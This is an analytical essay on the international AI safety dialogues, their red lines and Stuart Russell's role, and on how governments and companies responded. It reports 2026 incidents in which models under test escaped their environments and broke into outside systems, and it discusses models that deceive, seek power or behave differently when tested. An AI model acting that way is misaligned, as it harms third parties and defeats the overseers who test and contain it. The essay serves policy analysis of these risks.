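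The other demand is for research on safe-by-design systems, which developers build to be safe from the start instead of adding safeguards to a finished model. Most existing safeguards are added afterwards. Gu Yu (古雨, 2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, writes that the Beijing statement focuses on setting limits and preventing misuse, while the Shanghai statement focuses on the alignment and control of very capable systems. Gu also reports that Russell signed the Shanghai statement.

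### London and the shift to limiting damage

The London statement of April 2026 returns to misuse in much more specific terms. The signers warned that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain cyberattack capabilities that previously only states had. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still prevent damage on the scale of a whole society.

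This forecast has a deadline, April 2027, which is unusual in these statements. But "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" could mean anything from one clever exploit to the ability to shut down a power grid, so people may disagree about whether the forecast came true. The signers also asserted that frontier systems finish in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and that they can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The text that Tsinghua University published has only one footnote, which defines "non-state actors", so readers have to look elsewhere for the evidence.

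On cyberattacks, the signers wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds together. A model above a threshold would have to be tested before release and might be delayed. They asked for a legal compact on this because they did not want to rely on voluntary commitments alone. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to powerful models so that the defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers got the same tools. Later users of the most dangerous models would have to prove their identity. Governments would strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and pay for the slow work of replacing old software.

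The signers described biological misuse as "not far behind". They said that within two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. By mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, but that is far from producing a weapon, and the signers did not claim otherwise.

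Their proposals included mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and tiered oversight like the safety levels of biological laboratories. They also recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, but conceded that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge until better safeguards existed.

The London statement mentions neither red lines nor safety cases. In Beijing the signers said that no AI system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously. In London they recommended access controls for "models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities", which only makes sense if such models will exist. They still warned of loss of control, so they may have seen this as an emergency measure alongside the older demands. In practice, though, access controls answer the question Venice left open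 by letting developers release dangerous models to people they have checked.

### The red lines as rules

To apply the Beijing lines, a regulator would first have to decide what the words mean. "Explicit human approval" is the easiest of the three difficult phrases, but it is still ambiguous. If a manager tells an AI system to keep improving the company's training software, and over the next month the system designs a better successor, the manager has approved the project but none of the steps. A stricter rule could require a named person to approve every training run above a certain size, and compliance could be checked in a log. That rule would not limit the speed of approved improvement, which is why some campaigners want more. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published with two other organisations, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps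 build better AI.

"Unduly" is harder to define. Any useful agent acquires some power, for example when it opens an account, rents a server or persuades a customer. A regulator could forbid an agent to acquire more access than its task requires, but someone would have to write down what every task requires. Influence over people is even harder to measure. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have turned many of the same concerns into red lines and early-warning indicators, which a companion report used to evaluate 18 models. Concordia AI says the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception, among other things. It has no separate category for power seeking, perhaps because nobody knew how to test for it.

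The word "consistently" is hard to apply statistically. A model that deceives nobody in 300 independent tests could still have a true deception rate of about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Few people would call 1% consistent, but at that rate the model would deceive people 10,000 times a day if it had the same opportunity in a million daily conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which fails if the model can tell them apart.

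Better tests would help, and scientists are working on them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Russell co-wrote, lists measuring AI risk and assessing dangerous capabilities, propensities and loss of control among its research topics. But tests cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting supports verification but considers it naive to think that verification can remove all the politics from the technology, including the decision about where to set red lines.

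The signers respond to these uncertainties by placing the burden of proof on developers, as the *Science* paper does, so a model stays unreleased if nobody can tell whether it would cross a line. This deals well with the weakness of tests, because a developer can no longer benefit from a test that found nothing. But the vague words remain a problem, because a developer cannot prove that its system will never "unduly" gain influence until somebody defines the word. Without a definition, a regulator who disliked the company could reject any proof it offered.

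### Russell on red lines and proof

With his "Full stop" after Ditchley, Russell accepted the harshest consequence of this burden of proof, that developers may have to wait a very long time. He had also supported red lines before the dialogues began. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he proposed a mandatory kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. Three months later the Oxford signers demanded the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, and the Beijing list includes both his examples.

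The statements also share Russell's interest in proof. His research centre, CHAI, aims at "provably beneficial systems". The Beijing signers would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as evidence from developers, and in Venice they added that testing alone was insufficient for advanced systems. Between those two meetings, in May 2024, Russell, Bengio, David Dalrymple and others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which explains what such a guarantee could look like. The guarantee has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification.

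A guarantee of this kind could cover every situation in the mathematical model, including those that no tester thought of. But it is only as good as that model, and the real world is hard to describe mathematically. It also needs a precise specification. An engineer could specify that a program must never send data outside a closed network, and perhaps prove that it won't, but could not do the same for the word "unduly" in the power-seeking line. The approach is promising for the replication and cyberattack lines, at least in restricted settings, but has little to offer on power seeking. Proofs about large AI models remain far off. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's project on formal verification, for example, checks the code that AI agents write rather than the models themselves.

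The Shanghai demand for safe-by-design systems also fits Russell's work, since he has long wanted to replace machines that pursue fixed objectives. In an interview in Shanghai days after the dialogue, he told Yicai that developers should put safety ahead of a race to build ever more advanced black-box systems (*AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*).

None of this shows that Russell wrote these passages. Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also signed in Beijing and Venice, and could as easily have contributed its ideas. Other passages resemble the work of other signers. The Beijing plan to audit countries and make market access depend on the result closely follows a 2023 proposal by the Oxford political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, and Trager signed in Beijing. Russell also signed the London statement, although its measures, such as identity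 checks and DNA screening, have little connection with his research.

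## How governments, companies and critics responded

A week after the Beijing meeting, Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) named Russell among the signers and listed the red lines. Its only individual comment comes from a participant in the meeting, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who found "remarkable agreement" on AI safety.

The Beijing signers included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and British government officials, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Around the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, met a vice-minister of science and Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. AI safety was on the agenda, but Concordia AI notes that the official summaries don't specify which risks they discussed. Russell spoke on a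 panel in the main forum of the World AI Conference, which opened the day after the dialogue ended. The best-known policymaker in Venice was Mary Robinson, who had left the Irish presidency in 1997 and could offer public support but no government vote or funding.

The statements were not binding. Two weeks after the Beijing meeting, Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science, warned that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but he announced no new policy. The executives from Zhipu AI and ByteDance who signed in Beijing had not previously expressed much concern about frontier risks, so their signatures were notable, but Concordia AI points out that they did not commit either company to any safety measure.

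### Registration, audits and the safety budget

Five days after the Beijing meeting ended, Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law. They must have written nearly all of its 96 articles before the meeting, though the draft looks like a response to it. Developers would have to register "critical AI systems", including foundation models above some unspecified size, and test them every year. The draft exempts free open-source models, which the Oxford signers wanted governments to register. It was only a proposal by academics, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping was still calling for new AI laws.

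The European Union has the closest thing to a registration requirement now in force. Its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and to assess and reduce those models' serious risks. European legislators were already negotiating the Act before the first dialogue.

American oversight is less public. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but chose not to publish it. The administration had also blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. It lifted the block in October, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026). The *Science* paper called for auditors to have access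 by right, and they do not have that right if the government can block and restore their access.

Russell sat on an outside panel that graded nine leading developers for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Such a panel can embarrass a company but has no power to make it open its records.

The demand that one-third of AI research money go to safety has had the least success. No government or leading developer has announced that it will spend that much, and even some signers ask for less. Soon after signing in Beijing, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, publicly supported spending at least 10 or 15%. He pointed out that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95% of their development costs on safety. Concordia AI notes that another signer, Ya-Qin Zhang, also asked for less than a third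 when speaking for himself. A new round of grants from China's main science fund came in the same month as all these appeals and put hardly any more emphasis on alignment than before.

### Promises by companies

If-then commitments fared much better at first. On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published the paper, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

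The timing is striking, but it is weak evidence that the paper influenced the pledges. The British and South Korean governments must have negotiated them before the paper came out, and Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023, a month before the preprint. The scientists supported an idea already circulating among companies and evaluators, and may have made it more respectable.

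The pledges also let each company choose its own thresholds and change them later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited this decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The *Science* paper had proposed turning such promises into rules for all companies, but regulators had been too slow to do so, and a company that pauses alone can expect its rivals to carry on.

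By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed a set of voluntary commitments on matters such as safety teams, testing and data security. The version released that month added a promise to take part in international dialogue, but its new wording on "frontier fields" doesn't define the risks. Concordia AI found the companies' published accounts of their practices rather generic. None of the commitments it describes ties a particular safeguard to a particular capability, so they are not if-then commitments.

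### The White House accord and Xi Jinping's speech

In 2026 the leaders of both countries addressed the subject within about two months of each other. Xi spoke first, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for international limits on AI and collected the statements to show that China would cooperate.

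Specialists were more careful. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She says he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by it, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change in stance, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, but notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

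In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on voluntary safety measures. The accord has the right signatories, but Reuters reports that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Xi could enforce nearly anything on Chinese developers, but he promised nothing specific. Neither the accord nor what Xi promised comes close to the binding, verifiable requirements that the scientists wanted in Venice.

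The dialogues may have contributed to both, but there is better evidence for other causes. *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the accord to a run of hacking incidents and to warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned on 9 September over the risk of human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after his resignation, as heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

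In China's case, none of the DigiChina contributors credits the dialogues. Lu comes closest. She thinks Chinese leaders want to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns, now that Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, and she cites the signers of a 2025 appeal for red lines as one such audience. If she is right, the influence would be indirect.

Chinese officials had also used similar language before the dialogues began. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that countries must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports UN talks on an international institution for AI, is dated 20 October 2023, the day the Ditchley meeting ended. Chinese leaders also have other advisers. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July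 2025 that self-improving AI could escape human control. Participants in the dialogues may well have given officials the same warning in private, but no public record shows that doing so changed a policy.

### Later appeals with the same agenda

The scientists' agenda has spread most visibly through other documents by experts, often the same experts. In 2025 Singapore's government gathered researchers to agree on priorities for safety research. Russell was on the committee that prepared the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and the committee used the *Science* paper as one of its sources. No such link is documented for the government measures. All four conveners of the Ditchley meeting then sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

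Both documents won wide support partly because they avoid policy. The first excludes policy research, and the contributors to the second describe it as "not a policy document". People from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei could therefore contribute to the 2026 text without accepting licensing requirements or red lines. Like the London signers three months earlier, the contributors gave more weight to limiting damage. They made societal resilience a separate area of research because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

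The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, was bolder, asking the UN to establish enforced global controls by the end of 2026. Its signers included Hinton, Bengio and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, according to *AI experts urge UN to draw red lines around the tech*. The idea and several of the signers are the same as in Beijing, though that doesn't show that one led to the other. As of December 2026, no such controls exist. That month, the London think tank Chatham House was still urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

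A month after the Global Call, Russell signed a shorter appeal against superintelligence, meaning AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that the signers wanted to ban its development until it was reliably safe and controllable. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) followed in October and drew many computer security researchers, such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. News reports name Hinton and Bengio as its leading signers and do not mention Russell, so they are not enough to attribute its views to him.

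| Document | Date | People involved | Main request | Russell's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | Over 100 participants from 11 countries | Technical safety research | One of eight on the planning committee |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Over 200 signers | Enforced global limits by the end of 2026 | His centre, CHAI, was one of the organisers |
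| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders | No superintelligence until it is safe and controllable | Signatory |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries | Technical safety research, including resilience and AI agents | One of 14 on the steering committee |
| Open letter on cybersecurity | October 2026 | 420 signers from 34 countries | Containment, incident reporting and an international body | None in news reports |

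The international body proposed in the October letter would standardise ways of containing and aligning models, and would keep and eventually publish a record of containment failures. This is narrower than the Venice plan for emergency preparedness, so it is probably more achievable. China has founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes it in DigiChina as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. American developers are therefore unlikely to report their failures to it.

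### The 2026 incidents and the Beijing line on cyberattacks

The October letter followed several incidents in which models under test escaped poorly secured environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI had not intended this, and later conceded that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported incidents.

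To cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks, a model must be able to do serious harm autonomously. The incidents show that the models acted autonomously, since nobody told them to attack those organisations, but not that they could do serious harm. A break-in may do little damage, so to prove that a model crossed the line, a regulator would need evidence that it could have done much more. A model that can enter a company's systems unaided plausibly could, but this is an inference.

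In these incidents, the models did their damage during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. This supports the *Science* paper's demand that auditors have access from the start of development, and the Venice proposal for a safety case before further training.

The scientists who wrote in October asked developers to keep models that can hack disconnected from the internet at first, and to allow more access only as containment improved. They did not ask developers to destroy these models. Crellin (2026) reports in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that more than 100 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made a related appeal in August for a global effort on cyber defence. The firms wanted AI developers to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training. The London signers had asked in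 April for defenders to get early access. Press reports link the companies' letter to the July break-in, not to the London statement.

### Engineering failures or signs of loss of control

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He argues that the incidents mainly show bad engineering and reveal little about existential risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, to which Russell contributed, gives this view some unexpected support by stating that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

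The letter accepts that the incidents were partly an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security, but replies that developers also have little ability to predict what their models will do, and that both problems need work. This seems right. Unlike a dangerous chemical, a capable model may search for weak points in its container. Better containers would have stopped these models, but a model that breaks into other companies during a test is still pursuing its task in a way nobody wanted.

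LeCun's wider case has held up less well. According to The Decoder, in 2025 he called it "intellectually dishonest" of Anthropic's chief executive to warn of AI's dangers while building it, and argued that large language models were heading for a dead end. The first complaint is about motives and may be fair regardless of what the models can do. The second is hard to reconcile with the fact that models now complete software tasks lasting more than a working day.

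### Whose consensus

The organisers chose who attended the dialogues, and attendees decided whether to sign, so agreement among the signatories is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Many experts evidently think the subject deserves work but do not share the alarm of the Beijing statement. Thirty-five percent of respondents thought that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, a claim Russell has spent years disputing.

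Field found two clusters of belief. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool, while others saw it as an agent that may escape control. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Field concluded that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But doubt about the danger could be why these people knew less, since people who find it implausible have little reason to read about it.

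The survey is weak evidence for exact percentages. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine points, and only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. A far larger survey by AI Impacts, which Field cites, also found the field divided, with roughly 40% of respondents seeing more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

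The signers can reply that they never claimed to represent everyone. Their agreement is interesting because it crosses a political divide, and a representative sample of machine-learning researchers would not include a former Chinese vice-minister. This answers the charge of bias well, but it doesn't justify every use of the word "consensus". The statements don't reliably show what each signer would defend alone. Zhang Hongjiang, for example, signed a demand for a third of the budget and then asked for less than half of that.

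### Present harms

Some critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, asked its experts about this in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), Chatham House urges readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to treat it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

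Some of the scientists' proposals would help with both present harms and extreme risks. Incident reports and outside audits can reveal a chatbot that reinforces users' delusions as well as one that can hack. The 2026 Singapore text also covers sexual abuse images and harm to mental health. Its contributors consider the science on abuse images fairly mature and blame the continuing problem on safeguards that users can easily remove and on slow adoption of shared standards. More research on loss of control takes little away from the work on abuse images.

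The charge that extreme risks crowd out other concerns about AI is strongest for political attention, which is scarcer than research topics. The London statement concentrates on cyberattacks and biological misuse, and a minister who gives it a month of parliamentary time has a month less for issues such as chatbots and children. Nobody has measured how much crowding out has happened.

### A public good between rivals

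The Venice signers called AI safety a global public good. Economists use the term for something, such as a stable climate, that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains why markets provide too little of such goods. Suppose a safety measure costs $3 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm, spread evenly over ten countries. Each country would save only $1 billion, so none would pay for it alone, and each would hope that another did.

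They worry that the label makes safety everybody's responsibility, which may let the few companies and states that build frontier AI avoid their own. Sharing safety research may also spread dangerous abilities, because some of it makes models more capable. And safety rules written elsewhere may keep poorer countries from using AI for their own development. The critics are friendly, and two of the co-authors, Robert Trager and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, signed dialogue statements.

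They also describe a way out of the free-rider problem. In the same example, a country that expected to suffer half the harm would save $5 billion, so it would pay the $3 billion whether or not others helped. The United States and China may be in this position. But each could then set standards that suit itself, and acting separately could make their race worse.

The oldest doubt about the dialogues is whether the United States and China can act together. In *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, found catastrophic risk at the top of the agenda before Xi met Donald Trump in September 2026. It told readers not to count on the two leaders to slow down AI, but not to count them out either. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials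 had announced plans for a line the two governments could use to alert each other to AI incidents.

The usual reply is that rivals can share safety knowledge without losing much. The first Singapore Consensus compared this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI risk with disease instead. Both comparisons suit an incident line, because a warning about a runaway model reveals few secrets. They apply less well to the limits on development that the scientists want, since a government that keeps such a limit while its rival secretly breaks it could fall behind in military power.
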